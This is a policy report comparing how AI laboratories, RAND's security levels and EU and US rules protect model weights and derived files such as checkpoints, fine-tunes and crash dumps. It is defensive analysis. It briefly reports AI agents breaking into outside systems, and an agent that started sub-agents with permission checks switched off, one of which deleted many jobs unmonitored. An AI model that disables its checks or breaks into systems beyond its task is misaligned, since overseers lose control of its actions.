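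A profiler trace records which operations a program ran and how long each took. It normally contains no weights, but it can show the number of layers and the dimensions of the matrices, which many laboratories keep secret. These details would help a thief who already had unlabelled weights or activations.

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory from the moment it failed. It is the most dangerous of these files because it can contain the weights themselves. A dump from one of 16 GPUs holding the invented model could contain 125 GB of weights. A dump of a server's main memory may also contain a decryption key. Even a program running in a TEE can write a readable dump of its own memory when it fails.

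In 2023, hackers linked to China read US officials' email using a Microsoft signing key that the company suspects they stole from a crash dump. Microsoft said that a dump made in 2021 had accidentally included the key, and that staff had moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging system on the ordinary company network. The hackers had taken over the account of an engineer with access to that system. In 2024, Microsoft added that it had not found a dump containing the key, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

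Error logs are much smaller, but they often have the most readers. A program that fails on an invalid number may print part of the matrix around it, and one that rejects a request may print the customer's prompt.

| File | Who can usually read it | What to do | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention cache | Serving engineers, administrators of the cache servers | Encrypt it before it leaves the GPU or CPU's protected memory, and delete it within hours | Studying attention in real conversations |
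| Profiler trace | Performance engineers, sometimes the chip maker | Add up times by type of operation before the trace leaves the zone | Finding one slow layer, getting outside help |
| Crash dump | Engineers on call, staff who run the crash-reporting system | Turn off full dumps by default, encrypt any exceptions, open them only inside the zone and delete them after the repair | Diagnosing a rare fault that doesn't happen again |
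| Error log | Most engineers | Allow only error codes and set fields, and delete old entries after a few weeks | Tracing a bad value to its source |

A storage scan for weight formats will miss most of these files, so the laboratory should control them through each program's approved configuration. The configuration can turn off memory dumps, set how detailed the logs are and specify where the program writes its cache.

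## Where laboratories, standards and laws draw the line

Most published rules on protecting "model weights" don't list the files that count as weights. A company could therefore leave its checkpoints or its helpful-only models unprotected and still claim to follow its own policy. Four questions help compare the rules: which files does each one cover, from what point in training, against which people, and must a machine pass attestation before it can open the files?

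### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic has published more about weight security than most developers. It sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels, and has used ASL-3 for its strongest models since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the model weights to be protected as "the trained numerical parameters that embody our AI’s intelligence and capabilities". This definition covers a full fine-tune, a helpful-only model and a quantized copy. It does not cover saved activations or optimizer values, though a training state also contains weights.

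At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This would stop someone from quietly copying a checkpoint, provided the approval system also covers checkpoint storage. Anthropic said its controls still had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce.

The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, sets out which attackers ASL-3 should stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use untargeted methods. It leaves out states that target Anthropic specifically. A footnote then removes many of the employees. It divides insiders by their permissions:

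- A "basic" insider has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process weights. ASL-3 covers this person.
- A "sophisticated" insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. ASL-3 does not cover this person, however little they know about hacking.

Most people who make checkpoints, fine-tunes and test variants would fall into the excluded group. Two-party approval still applies to them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its controls would stop them. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to withstand insiders.

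The footnote previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Anthropic left out targeted state attacks on the grounds that the model should not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. That reasoning is weaker for an employee acting alone, who could publish the weights or sell them to someone less capable than a state.

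Version 2.2 also set conditions for storing a model, so it covered weights that nobody was using. If a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, Anthropic could keep the weights on a single-purpose isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, it would delete them. Meanwhile, it would not train another model to the same level of capability. It measured capability in effective compute, which is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better methods.

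Suppose the model that still needs protection took 100 units of effective compute to train and its successor will take 400. The successor's training would have to pause at 100 units until the security was ready. Checkpoints from before the pause could stay under the weaker ASL-2 rules.

The policy was looser about fine-tunes. It required full testing if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A single new fine-tune would normally meet neither condition, although the officer in charge of the policy could still order a test.

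### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate AI research, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July.

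For models that automate research, the recommendations also cover malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive. They mention unauthorised modification of models and the less restricted tools that staff use, which comes close to describing helpful-only variants. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, so the employees whom version 2.2 excluded are covered only by a standard that Anthropic would like all developers to meet together.

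The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) repeats the exclusion of insiders with access to weight-processing systems and lists ten notable controls. One blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter. This could be especially useful for derived files because it applies even to copies nobody has listed. However, it would not distinguish between well-guarded and badly guarded stores inside the perimeter.

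The same report inventories the models Anthropic serves by category, with entries for customers' fine-tunes, Claude Gov (a version for national security work that refuses fewer requests) and models that only staff use. The entry for other fine-tuned models describes their capabilities as "Presumably similar to underlying base models" and their alignment as not evaluated. At the time, the most capable base for those fine-tunes was Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not need ASL-3 protection. The inventory covers models in use, so outsiders cannot infer from the absence of training checkpoints how Anthropic stores them.

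Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. According to a security blogger's account, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report again lists ten controls but redacts caveats on six without identifying which six. A redacted caveat might exempt certain checkpoints from two-party approval, or it might have nothing to do with derived files. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that it could not stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods, and says no other frontier developer could either.

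The August report also shows why rules that begin at release are inadequate, since the weights most worth stealing may belong to a model that is never released. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than its Mythos models and does not plan to release it. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

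Anthropic's plans are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier targets, lists seven candidate security projects from February. Two would have directly addressed checkpoints, fine-tunes and compressed copies. One was a study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing throughout model research and development. The other was a pilot in which all staff, including those doing training and research, would work with models through software interfaces and never handle raw weights. In April, Anthropic started neither and instead chose a small simulation of work under extreme security and a method for proving which weights produced an answer.

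In May, Anthropic said that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, Anthropic (2026) had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would slow its work, although it had not focused on physical security. It planned to move inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future", but gave no timeline for training or research, which produce most derived files.

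The answer-checking prototype verifies that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that someone had replaced the approved model with a modified one, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying a file. A third goal, which may help more with the inventory, is for Anthropic to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027. AI systems will search these records for signs of theft and suspicious behaviour by insiders. If the records are that complete, they should also show which job made each checkpoint.

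### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, applies to distilled models and incremental updates when their capabilities rise unexpectedly and significantly. A distilled model that keeps most of a dangerous teacher's ability could therefore fall outside the policy. Safeguards for a "High" capability must be ready before deployment, while those for a "Critical" capability must also work during development, which means they can cover training checkpoints.

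OpenAI has at times gone further than that wording. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company moved a whole family of checkpoints to restricted storage and began changing their keys. This was an emergency measure for one family and doesn't show how OpenAI stores the others.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend security roughly at SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. If the company follows RAND closely, it will store a model at SL3 centrally, limit copying and protect the model from insiders, and it should do the same for the model's checkpoints. But the framework asks only for general alignment with each level, so the company can decide how to treat each kind of file.

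Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, limits access to a "high" risk model to a core research team and access to a "critical" one to a small number of experts. It commits Meta to protecting against hacking and theft but doesn't name a class of attacker. In August 2025, xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing "critical model information", a phrase it did not define but which might cover checkpoints, activations and training methods. A month earlier, Krebs had reported the second leaked key to xAI's private models. The leaked keys gave access to the models' answers rather than their weights, so the leaks don't disprove xAI's claim, but they are a reason to want evidence for it.

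### RAND's SL3 and the SL5 draft

RAND's 2024 security levels cover checkpoints and backups as well as finished models, but RAND offered them only as rough guidance. In August 2026, it turned Security Level 3 (SL3) into a list of 262 controls against 31 attack vectors, with a timescale of six to 12 months. An auditor can check each control, but the result still depends on which files the laboratory shows the auditor. For example, a control can work on every production model while an old checkpoint remains in ordinary storage.

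Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft (Thiergart et al., March 2026) sets its boundary by activity, placing all training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research on a covered model inside a weight enclave. Checkpoints, adapters and files of activations are protected because the machines that write them are in the enclave. No other document in this comparison protects saved activations so directly.

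Under the draft, a model becomes covered when it passes a capability threshold, but on the first day of training there is nothing to test. The organisation has to either predict the result and begin inside the enclave, or begin outside and move the run if a test shows danger. Moving it would leave earlier checkpoints, staging folders and backups on less secure machines, so an organisation that expects a run to cross the threshold should designate it as covered from the first save.

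### What the laws count as a model

The security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to protect a model along the "entire model lifecycle". The requirement ends only when the developer publishes the parameters or securely deletes them, so it still covers retired models. Developers may phase in the measures as a model's capabilities grow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

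Guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 treat everything a developer does to its model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same lifecycle. A helpful-only fine-tune or a 4-bit copy is therefore another form of the original model, so nobody has to decide separately whether the law covers it.

The Code's measures for unreleased parameters also include "hardware-based, attested trusted execution environments" to protect the parameters in use. Developers must use these environments "as appropriate", but may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. A laboratory could therefore train on ordinary servers and argue that its other defences were adequate.

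California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted through training". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes calculations used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A fine-tune of a frontier model therefore also counts as a frontier model.

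SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". The framework must therefore cover insiders, but the law does not set a security level, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak protection.

Distilled models usually fall below these limits. By a common estimate, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Training the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens would take 6 × 30 billion × 5 trillion = 9 × 10²³ calculations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. SB 53 doesn't mention the teacher model's computing.

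The EU's AI Act can give a different result. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, and its preamble includes the generation of synthetic training data in that total. If the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter teacher wrote all 5 trillion of the student's training tokens, at about two calculations per parameter for each token, that would add 10²⁵ calculations and put the student over the limit. If the teacher wrote only 5 billion tokens, it would add a thousandth as many, and the student would stay well below the limit.

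The next table applies both sets of definitions to the files a laboratory makes from one frontier model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ calculations. It relies on a plain reading of the definitions, and a court could read them differently.

| File | Is it covered under the EU Code? | Is it covered under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 20% of the run | Yes, perhaps with lighter measures | Doubtful, since it has used only 0.8 × 10²⁶ calculations |
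| Checkpoint near the end | Yes | Yes |
| Full fine-tune or helpful-only model | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter stored separately | Probably | Unclear until someone merges it with the model |
| Quantized copy | Yes | Yes, unless rounding changes what counts as a trained parameter |
| Small distilled model | Only if it qualifies by itself | Normally no |
| Saved activations | No, they are not parameters | No, they are not parameters |

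The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used over 10²⁶ calculations in training. It also covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million. In some circumstances, it treated theft of a frontier model's weights as a safety incident. The governor signed the act that December on condition of amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the final definition may differ from the June one.

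A $5 million minimum still misses cheap copies. At $3 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys about 1.7 million GPU-hours. A laboratory could spend far less to fine-tune a small model on its frontier model's answers, and the small model could gain most of the frontier model's ability in one dangerous skill. A threshold based on the small model's abilities would cover it, but someone would have to test the model first.

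### The rules side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the rule's wording does not settle the point. The companies may have stricter internal rules.

| Rule | Files covered | From what point | Against which people | Attestation required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Model weights | Before it stores or deploys a model past the threshold; earlier if training reaches an equal level | Non-state groups, untargeted state attacks, employees without access to weight systems | Not stated |
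| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Model weights | When a model passes a capability threshold | At least the same people as ASL-3 | Not stated |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Frontier models, some updates and distilled models | Before deployment for High, during development for Critical | No fixed class | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Model weights | When a model reaches a critical capability level | Depends on the RAND level, from SL2 to SL4 | Only through RAND's SL4 measures |
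| Meta (February 2025) | Frontier models | When Meta rates the risk high or critical | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI (August 2025) | "Critical model information" | Not stated | Motivated non-state actors | Not stated |
| RAND's SL3 (2024) | Weights and their copies | During training | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | No; confidential computing starts at SL4 |
| SL5 draft (March 2026) | Covered models and the systems that read their weights | During training, once the organisation designates the model | Top-priority state operations, including insiders | Requires signed code and accelerators that guard their own memory |
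| EU Code (July 2025) | Unreleased model parameters | Throughout the lifecycle, in stages | Outsiders, insiders and other attackers the developer expects | As appropriate |
| SB 53 (2025) | Unreleased weights of models above 10²⁶ calculations | Not stated for unfinished models | Internal and external parties | Not stated |
| RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Frontier models and some distilled models | Before deployment | Includes sophisticated actors | Not stated |

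Each company sets its own capability thresholds, so two laboratories whose policies have identical wording could protect very different sets of checkpoints. The documents also differ in how binding they are. A California developer has to follow the framework it publishes, while Anthropic can miss a roadmap goal and simply report that it did.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation that runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but it ran its models in data centres belonging to companies such as Amazon and Google, which compete with it in AI and control the machines that hold its weights. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to withstand a determined espionage team inside one of those companies.

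Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every deployment environment, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. His reply addresses the accusation that Anthropic gave its partners easier rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would stop a partner's own administrators.

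Version 2.2 of the policy is ambiguous about whether ASL-3 has to stop an Amazon or Google engineer who can read a server's memory. It does if the engineer counts as a corporate spy, but not if they count as an insider with access to a system that processes weights, because the policy excludes such insiders. The exclusion seems to have been written with employees in mind, but it defines insiders by their access, and a cloud administrator may have more access than most of Anthropic's staff.

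Anthropic's published measures require partners to use equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. These would deter a single dishonest technician but would do less against a partner's management, which appoints the people who approve and review access. Attested key release, with the key service outside the partner's control, would provide stronger evidence, though physical attacks like TEE.fail would remain possible.

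The problem extends to derived files. In February, Anthropic listed fine-tuned models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, as well as on its own service. ai.rud.is reports that by August Anthropic expected protecting weights to become harder, partly because of new computing capacity "across providers at uneven security maturity". This forecast doesn't prove a breach of the 2025 standard, but it supports Habryka's view that weights are only as secure as the provider holding them.

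A different kind of failure by a partner has already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three break-ins by Claude models to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. The models were running without their cyber safeguards and reached the internet by mistake. Nobody stole weights, but a contract requiring equivalent controls would not have prevented such an error unless someone had checked the configuration.

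### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Incidents reveal more about practice than policies do, though they mostly show what went wrong. The August Risk Report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff discovered the agents. Neither the employee's AI use nor the agents' activity was monitored.

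Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. An agent that copied a checkpoint might have caused no visible damage, though storage controls or egress limits might have caught the copy. The incident shows that people working on the most sensitive machines could avoid one of the company's main ways of detecting problems, but not that weights were exposed.

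The evidence about OpenAI in The Indian Express's November report varies in strength. Will DePue's remark about speed and security is a former employee's opinion. The reported transfer of engineers to security work rests on one unnamed source, and could indicate serious weakness, serious repair work or both. The Hacktron break-in is firmer evidence. OpenAI replied that its code repository holds no weights, but this does not show how well the company protects the places where it stores its checkpoints and fine-tunes.

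Outside estimates of the laboratories' overall security are rough. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast that its fictional leading laboratory would be at about SL2 in early 2026 and still working towards SL3. They had not inspected a real company. Anthropic's account suggests that it aims for close to SL3 against outsiders and less against employees with access. None of the laboratories discussed here has published evidence that its checkpoints and research copies meet SL4.

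### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can compare the policies, see when a company changed them and notice how much it redacts. They can also ask for security certificates. In 2025, Anthropic held several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which involve independent audits. Such a certificate shows that auditors examined the company's controls within an agreed scope, which may not have included every copy of a model.

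Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and each year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its security works. A report must get a fuller external review if it covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and redacts information important to judging the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review of any report, though a review it requests may stay private. California's law forbids companies from making materially false statements about compliance with a published framework. It lets them redact security details but requires them to keep the unredacted version for five years.

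ai.rud.is reports that a staff member of METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. A similar test of weight security could give a trusted outsider an ordinary researcher's account and ask them to find the most valuable weights they could read or copy.

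A laboratory could also publish a few facts that would show whether it protects derived files without helping a thief much:

- **The definition.** The company would state whether "model weights" includes checkpoints, fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies and distilled models, and how it treats activations.
- **The starting point.** It would give the stage of training at which full protection begins and explain what happens to earlier saves.
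- **Coverage by type.** An auditor would report what share of each kind of file has encryption with attested key release. "All released models and 60 percent of late checkpoints" would be far more informative than "most weights".
- **The number of readers.** The company would give a range, such as 20 to 50, for the people who can get plaintext access to each type, including administrators at cloud partners.
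- **Missing copies.** An auditor would search a random sample of storage and backups and report how many weight files were absent from the inventory.
- **Time to lock a family.** In an unannounced exercise, staff would have to find and lock every descendant of one model, and the company would publish how long it took.

An auditor with access to the inventory and the storage must collect most of these figures, because a company can't count copies it doesn't know about. The exercise can be compared with OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in, when staff shut down one checkpoint six days after locking the rest of its family's prototype.
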